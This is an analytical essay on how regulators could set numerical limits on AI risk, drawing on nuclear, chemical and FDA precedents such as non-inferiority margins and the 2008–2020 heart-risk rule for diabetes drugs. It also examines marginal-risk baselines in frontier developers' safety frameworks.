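Researchers have proposed formats for AI risk limits more often than actual values. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that combine probability and severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the limit would instead be the probability of a described scenario, such as a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that risk were independent from year to year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be 65 percent. The figure is meant to illustrate the format, but it also shows how lenient a limit can be when the scenario covers everything from a brief local power cut to a national blackout.

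Caputo and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each defined as an X percent chance of Y harm. In their illustration, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. For relatively insignificant harm, the figures are 85 and 95 percent. They don't set actual boundaries, which they think should depend on society's tolerance for risk. They also don't give an exposure unit, such as per use or per year, so readers can't tell how strict the illustrated limits are.

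To account for uncertainty, Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer below each tier boundary, with a larger buffer where measurement is worse or the tier is more dangerous. For example, if the boundary is 1 percent and estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, a system would need an estimate below 0.1 percent to stay in the lower tier. For harms that nobody can quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, they would define the tiers by scenarios, from partial to full occurrence of the harm.

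Koessler and colleagues likewise leave the values open. They suggest, for instance, that AI should not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* broadly agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what it should be. The candidates included expert opinion, public preferences, cost-benefit analysis and limits borrowed from other industries. Campos and colleagues would use the norms of other industries as the default and have developers justify any significant departure from them.

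### Deriving a limit without an accident record

The aviation method works for AI failures that resemble familiar ones. Hospitals and pharmacies already have records of dosing errors, so a regulator could take the existing rate, decide what share AI may cause, and divide that share among types of error. For a catastrophe there is no existing rate. A regulator could still divide a total acceptable risk among developers or types of failure, but would have to set that total some other way.

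The nuclear and chemical limits do not have this problem, because they cap a person's risk of death regardless of how often the technology has failed before. However, they give strange results for events that kill many people at once. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million of the 340 million people in the United States, chosen at random. Each person's risk is then the chance of the catastrophe divided by 340, so a limit on individual risk would permit a chance of catastrophe 340 times as high as that limit.

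| Limit on one person's risk of death | Permitted yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million Americans |
|---|---|
| British upper limit for the public: 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 29 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level: 1 in a million a year | 1 in 2,900 |
| US nuclear goal: 0.1% of the risk from other accidents (about 200,000 deaths a year) | 1 in 5,000 |
| US chemicals convention, applied to deaths: 1 in a million over 70 years | 1 in 206,000 |

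The most lenient of these results is about 7,000 times the strictest, so the choice of precedent could matter more than anything a developer learns about its model. Few people would accept a 1 in 29 chance each year of a million deaths. The limits were meant to protect individuals, such as people living near a reactor, and under them a million separate deaths are as bad as one disaster that kills a million people.

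HSE recognised this problem and added a limit for large accidents. It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. In the table, the US nuclear goal permits the same frequency for a catastrophe that kills a million people, 20,000 times as many. If the permitted frequency instead fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for that catastrophe would be 1 in 100 million a year. No feasible amount of testing could confirm that an AI model meets such a limit, so a developer would have to rely on a risk model and expert estimates.

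This limit is probably the most suitable precedent for catastrophic AI risk, since it covers accidents that kill many people and does not require a record of AI accidents. But HSE based it on the risk that British society had been prepared to tolerate from the refineries and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Fischhoff's objection applies here too, because people tolerated those plants for their particular benefits and given the particular alternatives. A regulator that adapted the figure for AI would have to decide whether the comparison is fair, and whether the permitted frequency of accidents should fall in proportion to the number of deaths or faster.

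## Setting a margin against a baseline

A regulator that cannot defend an absolute limit can ask whether a new product is unacceptably worse than the one it would replace. Medicines regulators have the most experience with this comparison, and their method suits AI systems that take over a task from people. The method is harder to apply to catastrophic risks, because developers disagree about what to compare a model with.

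### Testing whether a model is unacceptably worse

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to rate how urgently patients in its emergency department need a doctor. Its triage nurses underrate the urgency of 5 percent of patients. The hospital would accept a slightly higher error rate from a model that never keeps anyone waiting, so it sets a margin of one percentage point.

The hospital can then run a non-inferiority test like those used in drug trials. If *p* is the model's error rate, *q* the nurses' error rate and *M* the margin, the null hypothesis is *p* − *q* ≥ *M*. The hospital collects ratings from both and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of differences consistent with the data. The model passes only if the upper end of that interval is below *M*. A model exactly one point worse than the nurses has a 2.5 percent chance of passing.

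A finding of no statistically significant difference between the model and the nurses, which the developer might prefer to report, can simply mean that the test was too small. If the nurses underrate 10 of 200 patients and the model underrates 16 of another 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from the model being about 2 percentage points better to 8 points worse. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the model may well be making more than twice as many errors as the nurses.

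A model can also be significantly worse and still pass. With 40,000 patients in each arm of the test, error rates of 5.0 percent for the nurses and 5.6 percent for the model would give an interval for the difference of 0.3 to 0.9 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the model is clearly worse, but it is also below the margin, so the model passes. The FDA gives a case like this as an example of a successful trial, and it cautions that success rarely justifies calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar".

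Careless testing makes it easier for a bad product to pass a non-inferiority trial, because it tends to hide the difference between the product and the baseline. A sponsor trying to show that a drug is better than a placebo has a reason to avoid carelessness, but the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial benefits from it. Suppose a model underrates 6.5 percent of triage patients and nurses underrate 5 percent, but the people grading the ratings overlook half of all errors. The model will seem to underrate 3.25 percent and the nurses 2.5 percent. The apparent gap of 0.75 points is within the margin, although the real gap of 1.5 points is not.

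### The FDA's two margins

The hospital's one-point margin was arbitrary. For trials of whether a drug works, the FDA derives the margin in two steps, set out in guidance it still lists as final.

The first margin, M1, is the established drug's full known effect compared with a placebo. A new drug that is worse by that much may do nothing. The trial usually has no placebo group, because it would be unethical to withhold a treatment that prevents death or lasting injury. The FDA therefore estimates M1 from earlier trials, typically using the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate.

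The second margin, M2, is the largest acceptable loss of that effect for patients. It can't exceed M1, but is otherwise a matter of clinical judgement.

The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the established drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1 points, which became M1. The clinical judgement was that a new drug should keep at least half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and the FDA approved the drug. In principle, the margin allowed a drug that caused up to 10 more deaths per 1,000 patients than streptokinase.

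Earlier trials determined the 2.1 points, but no trial could show that half was the right share to keep. The FDA therefore wants strong evidence that a drug has not lost all of M1, but it may accept a result slightly beyond M2.

Drug companies objected to this discretion. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that they complained the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and that the final version did not redefine it. A European federation of drug-industry statisticians objected in its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* that a company would face a different standard of proof depending on whether it tested its drug against a placebo or another drug.

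Margins also faced a legal objection, that the statute requires a drug to be effective but not to be nearly as effective as its competitors. The FDA answered with a 1995 Clinton administration policy statement, which said that new treatments for life-threatening or contagious diseases must be as effective as approved ones. An AI regulator that set margins would probably need a clearer legal basis, since companies could otherwise challenge every margin as a standard the legislature never passed.

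The method also assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. If other treatments have improved since then, the old drug may now add less, which would make M1 too large. The hospital has a similar problem if its 5 percent figure comes from a study done before the nurses began consulting an AI assistant.

The FDA's guidance excludes safety trials. With a side effect, there is no benefit to preserve and so no M1 to cap the margin. The regulator has to decide directly how much extra harm to allow, as the FDA did for heart risk in diabetes drugs.

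### European and international guidance

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft that would replace guidance from 2000 and 2005. The consultation ended in May 2026, and the agency has not yet listed a final version. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the draft covers safety. It calls for a clinical justification of the margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

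The draft uses the FDA's arithmetic for showing that a drug works at all, but it is stricter about what counts as a clinical reason for a margin. Keeping a certain share of the old drug's effect isn't enough by itself, because a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable. In the triage example, suppose that seeing patients in order of arrival would wrongly delay 15 percent of them. The nurses underrate 5 percent, so their effect is 10 points. A rule that allows the loss of half that effect would accept a model that underrates almost 10 percent, nearly twice the nurses' rate.

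The two agencies also differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA says that an important advantage, such as better safety, may justify a larger M2 if the company shows that the drug has it. Under the European draft, a company planning a trial cannot justify a wider margin with an advantage it only expects the drug to have. It has to demonstrate the advantage, and regulators then weigh it against any loss of effect. The European rule seems better for AI, where developers can nearly always say that a model will be cheaper and faster than a person.

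Both agencies rely on guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Its guideline E10, on choosing what to compare a drug with, suggests other trial designs when the margin would have to be so small that the trial would be too large to run. In one, every patient gets the existing treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo. For the hospital, this would mean testing whether nurses who use the model do better than nurses who don't.

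### Why developers prefer wide margins

The number of patients that the hospital needs in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*M* − *d*)²

where *d* is the true difference between the two error rates, *p* − *q*. The 1.96 corresponds to the one-sided significance level of 2.5 percent and the 1.28 to a power of 90 percent. If the model is exactly as good as the nurses, a margin of one point requires about 10,000 patients per arm and a margin of two points requires about 2,500. Doubling the margin cuts the size of the test by three quarters.

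| Model's true error rate (nurses: 5%) | Patients per arm, one-point margin | Patients per arm, two-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 5.5% | 42,000 | 4,600 |

If it costs $50 per case to have experts establish how urgent the case really was, testing a model that matches the nurses costs $1 million with the narrow margin and $250,000 with the wide one. The saving is much larger for a developer whose model is slightly worse than the nurses. If the model's true error rate is 5.5 percent, the test needs only a ninth as many cases with the wide margin as with the narrow one. A developer whose model is clearly better than the nurses can afford the narrow margin.

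A company may therefore ask for a wide margin because testing is expensive or because it doubts the model, and a regulator can't easily tell which. The European draft deals with this by ruling out the choice of a margin on the grounds that a trial of practical size can meet it. If no feasible trial can exclude an important difference, the company should acknowledge that it cannot show the model is non-inferior to the expected standard.

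AI developers have one advantage over drug companies. A patient in a trial usually takes one drug or the other, but a nurse and a model can rate the same patient. If the nurse and model tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, comparing their ratings patient by patient requires a smaller sample than the formula gives.

Rare failures are still hard to test for. In the medicines example, the pharmacists' advice line gave a dangerous dose in 2 of 10,000 calls, and the margin was 1 in 10,000. By the same formula, a test would need about 420,000 conversations with the model and as many calls to pharmacists, compared with only 30,000 conversations to test against the absolute limit. A baseline can help explain why a failure rate is acceptable, but it makes that rate harder to verify because the tester has to measure two small rates instead of one.

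### How small losses add up

If the hospital replaces its model every year and compares each version only with the previous one, the error rate can creep up. If each of five new versions is one point worse than the last, the most the margin allows, the error rate rises from 5 percent to 10 percent. Medical researchers call this biocreep. It can happen when a drug slightly worse than its predecessor becomes the standard for testing the next one.

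A well-designed test makes the extreme case very unlikely. A version that is exactly one point worse has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that five in a row pass is about 1 in 100 million. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. Suppose that each version is half a point worse, perhaps because the developer keeps making the model cheaper to run. If the tests have 42,000 to 57,000 patients per arm, each version has a 90 percent chance of passing. There is then a 59 percent chance that all five pass and leave the hospital with an error rate of 7.5 percent.

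The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original nurses, which keeps the permitted error rate below 6 percent however many versions follow. Medicines regulators partly do this by insisting on a strong comparator. The European draft says the best available treatment is usually the right comparator for risks. The FDA suggests that when similar drugs differ considerably in effect, a company can test against the one with the largest effect.

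European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This amounts to a margin of zero against a baseline that becomes stricter as technology improves.

A fixed human baseline has the opposite weakness, because it can become too easy to meet. If the triage model improves until it underrates only 1 percent of patients, a later version could underrate almost six times as many and still be within one percentage point of the nurses' rate. Once a model is better than people at a task, the hospital also needs to compare new versions with the best earlier version.

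### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Developers of the most advanced models often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, rather than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider this sensible in general, partly because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate total risk with confidence. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where AI creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control.

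Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A relative margin also compounds. If each new model were allowed to be 20 percent riskier than the last, the risk could be about six times as high after ten models.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model is acceptable. In an invented example, a group that wants to build a biological weapon has a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with the help of a new model, and the company allows a margin of 1 in 10,000.

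| Baseline | Group's chance of success with the baseline | Increase from the new model | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 in 10,000 | No |
| The company's last model | 3 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | No |
| A rival's model | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Yes |

Every row describes the same model and the same danger, so the margin does not constrain a company that can choose its baseline after seeing the results.

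**Human performance** is a sensible baseline where the model does a job that people would otherwise do, as when companies compare self-driving cars with human drivers. The main difficulty is that the human error rate is often unknown. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, point out that organisations treat many long-standing processes as safe by convention, without data on how often they go wrong. The developer also benefits from choosing tired or inexperienced people for the comparison. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that researchers should measure human performance more carefully and report how they did it.

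A company can compare a new model with **its own last model**. This is the easiest comparison to make well, because the company has full access to both models and can run the same tests on them. It is useful for noticing when a new version has become worse. But it favours a company whose last model was already dangerous, and it allows the same drift as in the triage example.

Many studies of biological and cyber risks compare a model's help with what people can find through an internet search. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

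A pre-AI baseline protects the public best against drift because it stays fixed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls such a baseline clear and consistent, but objects that it could hold back a careful developer if others have weaker safeguards. The Forum also concedes that the alternative, a baseline that moves with the market, may lead to "risk creep".

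**Rivals' models.** Using rivals' models as the baseline mainly benefits developers that are behind. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing for open-weight models (which anyone can download) that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. The reasoning is that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But the framework notes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with these alternatives, and that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm will follow.

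### When companies compare themselves with rivals

Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because the added risk from Anthropic's own model would then be "small". OpenAI allowed itself a similar adjustment if it did not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Neither company gave a number for its margin.

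The companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get full help from one model, refusing the same help on another may achieve little. But according to Williams and colleagues, this argument requires that the terrorist know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely, since models have different strengths. The company must also judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly from outside, though developers find it hard to assess even their own.

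The argument mostly fails for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives its users harmful advice, a second company that weakens its safeguards exposes its own users too, so more people are harmed. Williams and colleagues add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

Even accurate comparisons could let the total risk grow. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company accepts a small increase and nobody notices the sum. This is the same process as biocreep, except that several companies take turns as the baseline. In the example above, ten successive releases that each added the full margin would raise the group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)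 calls comparing each open-weight release with the previous one a "slippery slope".

*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, adds that a company can make any increase look acceptable by releasing models more often in smaller steps. It mentions one possible answer, a limit on how fast marginal risk may rise. It also argues that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total, which is still far too much if the risk is human extinction.

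A reader disputed that arithmetic with an example. Suppose that each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the first such system has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The total risk is 89 percent with three developers and 86 percent with two. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points because the disaster would probably happen without it.

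The author accepted the correction, but the example strengthens the case against marginal risk. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that it contributed less than 3 points, so a margin of 3 points would let all of them continue. Koessler and colleagues see a related danger in counting the models that rivals are expected to release, since each company could then justify being reckless by predicting that others will be.

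A regulator could prevent most of this by fixing the baseline for everyone. If all developers had to compare their models with internet search as it was before AI, a margin of 1 in 10,000 would keep the group's chance of success at or below 2 in 10,000, unless it gained more by combining models. A developer could not do this alone, because its rivals could use a different baseline. But a fixed baseline would not limit the number of groups that try, so the regulator would still need an absolute limit on the total risk.

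## A worked case: the heart-risk limit for diabetes drugs

From December 2008 to March 2020, the FDA expected companies to show that any new drug for type 2 diabetes did not raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by more than a stated margin. This rule is probably the clearest precedent for a regulator setting a numerical limit on harm, because the FDA chose the limit, companies tested many drugs against it, and the FDA then dropped it.

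### The rosiglitazone affair

The FDA approves diabetes drugs because they lower blood sugar, which reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But blood sugar is a poor guide to a drug's effect on the heart, and heart disease and stroke cause most deaths among people with diabetes. Before 2008, trials typically lasted a year or less and often excluded patients with heart disease (Granger and Sharma, 2020, *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*).

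The FDA had approved one such drug, GlaxoSmithKline's rosiglitazone (Avandia), in 1999. In May 2007, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 98 percent). The analysis was possible because a 2004 court settlement had forced the company to post its trial results online (Medical Xpress, 2010).

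Only about 0.6 percent of the patients had a heart attack, so the estimate amounted to two or three extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, and a few misclassified cases could have changed it. The drug-safety researcher J. Rick Turner told the FDA's advisers that the analysis was too poor to deserve any weight.

In July 2007, those advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of ischaemic heart problems, which result from poor blood supply, according to FDAnews' *FDA Advisory Committees Recommend Keeping Avandia on Market*. They also voted 22 to 1 against removing it from sale. Nearly all of them thought the drug was harmful but not enough to withdraw, and they had no agreed figure for how much harm would be too much. The political reaction lasted for years, and in 2010 the Senate Finance Committee published details of what the FDA and the company had found in their internal analyses.

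Like rosiglitazone, muraglitazar, a drug the FDA never approved, raised concerns about heart risk. In its trials, 1.5 percent of patients who took it died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.7 percent of the control group. In July 2008, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether companies should have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk even for drugs that had shown no warning sign. The panel voted 14 to 2 in favor. One member explained that existing checks could not rule out such a risk in patients who so often have heart disease anyway, according to Healio's *FDA panel recommends expanded diabetes drug testing* (2012).

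### The two margins and the missing reasons

The FDA issued its rule that December and put it into effect at once. Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to compare the rate of cardiovascular events among patients on the new drug with the rate in a control group. Before applying for approval, the company had to show that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, called the risk ratio, was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could still get approval but generally had to run a further trial to show that it was below 1.3.

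The guidance was formally non-binding, but a 2007 law allowed the FDA to require the later trial. The agency also kept some discretion, warning that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

The FDA gave no reason in the guidance for either figure. It came closest to explaining 1.3 in a background paper (FDA, 2018), according to which most of the 2008 panel considered an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. The agency chose the middle of that range. It is unclear from the paper whether the panel thought patients would accept that much extra risk or only that companies could afford to test for it.

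There is even less justification for the figure of 1.8. The FDA most likely chose it for a practical reason, expecting that companies might meet this margin by pooling the trials they already ran before approval, provided those trials were longer and included sicker patients. That reason would not be an acceptable justification under the European draft on margins.

### What each margin cost to test

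The size of a heart-risk trial depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of patients. If two groups of equal size have *D* events between them, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√*D*. To pass, a drug's estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors below the logarithm of the margin *M*. For a harmless drug to have a 90 percent chance of passing, the logarithm of the margin must be another 1.28 standard errors higher. Solving for *D* gives

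*D* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *M*)²

For a margin of 1.8, ln *M* is 0.588 and the trial needs 122 events. For 1.3, ln *M* is 0.262 and it needs 611, five times as many. The first four columns of the table come from *History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance*, a 2018 presentation by FDA official Lisa Yanoff. Those columns and the last one are based on the assumption that 3 percent of patients have an event each year.

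| Margin | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest estimate that passes | Extra events per 1,000 patients a year if the true risk is at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 | 15 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 | 3 |

Companies planned trials around these numbers. The makers of sitagliptin expected to need about 14,000 patients and six years to reach 611 events, according to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. Before the rule, the trials submitted for saxagliptin's approval had produced only 40 events. Even with groups of equal size, 40 events can reliably rule out only a near-tripling of the risk.

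A harmful drug had a fair chance of meeting the first margin. Suppose a drug truly raised the risk by 43 percent, as Nissen and Wolski estimated for rosiglitazone. With 122 events, it would have about a 25 percent chance of meeting the 1.8 margin. With 611 events, its chance of meeting the 1.3 margin would be less than 1 in 1,000. The FDA therefore relied on the second trial to detect such a drug, and patients could be taking it for years before that trial ended.

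### What the trials found

At a meeting in October 2018, FDA staff presented nine completed trials or trial programmes. Every drug passed, with the upper end of the interval below 1.3. Four of the drugs also reduced cardiovascular events, which the rule did not require companies to show.

| Drug | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Other notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | 27% higher risk of hospital admission for heart failure |
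| Empagliflozin | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) | 38% lower risk of cardiovascular death |
| Liraglutide | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 22% lower risk of cardiovascular death |
| Semaglutide | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) | 76% higher risk of diabetic eye disease |
| Canagliflozin | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) | About twice the risk of amputation |

The benefits changed how doctors use these drugs. In December 2016, the FDA approved empagliflozin to reduce cardiovascular deaths, the first time it had allowed such a claim for a type 2 diabetes drug. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) notes that several trials also showed heart and kidney benefits beyond their original main outcomes.

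Whether a drug passes can depend on which events count as failures, as the saxagliptin trial shows. The drug had a risk ratio of 1.00 for the events counted against the margin. Those events did not include heart failure, and about seven more patients per 1,000 on saxagliptin went to hospital with it over roughly two years. Saxagliptin would have failed a separate 1.3 margin for heart failure, because the confidence interval reached 1.51. The shorter trials before approval had not revealed the problem.

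The diabetes specialist Jennifer Green told the 2018 meeting that a large cardiovascular outcomes trial could cost more than $500 million, according to Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). Another speaker, Robert Ratner, counted 26 trials with more than 190,000 patients. Critics had warned in 2008 that the rule would end the development of diabetes drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts (Part 3)* (2018). The FDA still approved 13 new non-insulin drugs for type 2 diabetes over the following decade, though nobody can count the drugs that companies abandoned because of the cost.

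### Why the FDA dropped the margins

The FDA asked the 2018 panel whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug, even one that had shown no sign of such a risk. The panel voted yes, 10 to 9. The members disagreed less than the vote suggests, because some who voted no objected to the wording of the question. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), most members wanted to replace the two-step test, and many supported a single margin before approval, such as 1.5. A separate group of experts preferred to require a margin of 1.3 for approval and drop the 1.8 margin (Sharma, Pagidipati and colleagues, 2020).

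In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance instead of adopting either proposal, and published a draft replacement, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which has no general margin. Under the draft, late-stage trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including 1,500 patients who take it for a year and 500 who take it for two. At least 600 patients should have cardiovascular disease, 500 should have chronic kidney disease and 600 should be over 65.

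The FDA's main reason was that none of the trials had found an increased risk of the heart problems that prompted the rule. It also cited the panel's view that trials after approval should be based on warning signs in a drug's own data. Ratner had argued that the agency should not force companies to run a study that would show no effect, and that cheaper designs could answer the same question. He added that more than 70 percent of adults with diabetes do not have cardiovascular disease, but most patients in the trials did.

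Even the original alarm now looks doubtful. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone in 2010, lifted the prescribing restrictions in 2013 after researchers re-examined a large trial, and ended the remaining safety programme in 2015. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, infers that the agency no longer believed the 2007 analysis.

Green had argued against generalising from "what 10 or so drugs do to people", and the arithmetic supports her. Even if ten randomly chosen drugs are all safe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of harmful drugs is still about 26 percent. Most of the panel also thought each drug needed its own assessment, because nobody knew why some drugs protected the heart. Without the large trials, doctors might not have learned about the heart failure or the amputations.

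The new requirements can leave a substantial risk undetected. Suppose a company studies its drug for 4,000 patient-years alongside a control group of the same size, and 1 percent of patients have a cardiovascular event each year. The trials would produce about 80 events, enough to reliably rule out a doubling of the risk but not a 50 percent increase.

The FDA had good reason to stop demanding a 611-event trial for every drug, but it replaced a limit on harm with a minimum amount of data. Companies now know how many patients to study but not how much extra heart risk would be too much. When a concern arises, the draft allows the agency to ask for enough events to exclude "a meaningful degree of risk", but it leaves that degree to be decided case by case. A single margin of 1.5 would have kept the standard public and required fewer than half as many events as 1.3.

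### Who moved the number, and what an AI regulator would lack

Two academics using public data started the process, and the FDA had a rule 19 months later. Outside experts suggested a range for the stricter margin, FDA officials chose both figures, and the companies paid for the trials. Patients had little say. The 19 voting members of the 2018 panel included one patient representative and one consumer representative. The FDA introduced the margins after a scare and withdrew them after a run of reassuring results. It did not publish evidence either time about how much extra heart risk patients would accept.

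An AI regulator could copy this division of work more easily than it could copy the trials. Heart attacks and strokes are common enough among high-risk patients that researchers can record hundreds in a few years. If an AI model's failures harmed only 1 in 10,000 users a year, a trial would need about six million user-years to reach 611 events. A service with a billion users accumulates that much use in just over two days. But the company would need a comparable group of people without access to the model, and somebody would have to find out what happened to everyone in both groups. In the diabetes trials, independent doctors checked each suspected heart attack without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

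A control group also works only if the product harms nobody except its users. A drug taken by one patient cannot cause a heart attack in another patient who is on a placebo. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the victims may be people who never used it, and a comparison of users with non-users could show no difference.

Another obstacle is that an AI developer may replace its model several times during a six-year trial, whereas a drug remains the same molecule throughout. The regulator would then have to decide whether results for one version apply to the next, much as the 2018 panel had to decide whether results for one drug applied to others of the same class.

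This method cannot be used for catastrophic harm. The diabetes trials ran until enough patients had suffered an event, which was tolerable because most of them would have suffered one without the drug. A trial of whether a model enables mass-casualty attacks would have to run until attacks occurred, so a regulator would need to set the limit and judge compliance without counting events.

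## Choosing how much proof to demand, and from whom

Besides setting margins of 1.8 and 1.3, the FDA's heart-risk rule for diabetes drugs required a 95 percent confidence interval, which gave a drug whose true risk was exactly at the margin a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The agency could have let companies run smaller trials by accepting a 10 percent chance, four times as high. Any test needs a limit on this chance and a rule about who has to supply the evidence.

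### Where 2.5 percent comes from

The convention goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In a 1925 handbook for researchers, he called it "convenient" to treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that extreme less than one time in 20. He did not derive the figure from the consequences of being wrong, and a year later he wrote that anyone who found it too weak could use one in 50 or one in 100.

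Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the theory of the two kinds of error in 1933, compared the choice to a criminal trial. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control both errors, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

The drug regulators' 2.5 percent is half of Fisher's 5 percent because chance can make a useless drug look either significantly better or significantly worse than a placebo, and only the first mistake leads to approval.

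For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful trials before approving a drug. A 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the agency took the plural to mean at least two. A useless drug has a 0.025 chance of passing each trial, so it passes both with a probability of 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. The agency chose both the two-trial minimum and the 0.025 threshold. The statute contains neither number, and its standard is whether qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works.

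A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing. The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. The table shows the results for 1,000 hypothetical drugs in trials that each have 90 percent power.

| Drugs that truly work | Approved after one trial | Approved after two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 effective, 22.5 useless | 81 effective, 0.6 useless |
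| 500 of 1,000 | 450 effective, 12.5 useless | 405 effective, 0.3 useless |

If few of the drugs work, a second trial keeps out about 22 useless drugs and rejects nine good ones, but if half of them work, it keeps out 12 and rejects 45. The case for a second trial is therefore much weaker when companies test only promising drugs.

One large trial can protect against chance results as well as two ordinary ones if it uses a significance level of 1 in 1,600 and enrols nearly twice as many patients as a single ordinary trial. But a flaw in its design would affect all the data. An AI developer that runs the same test questions twice has the same problem. If the questions were too easy, the second run wouldn't show it, but a second team that wrote its own questions might discover it.

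### The FDA's move to one trial

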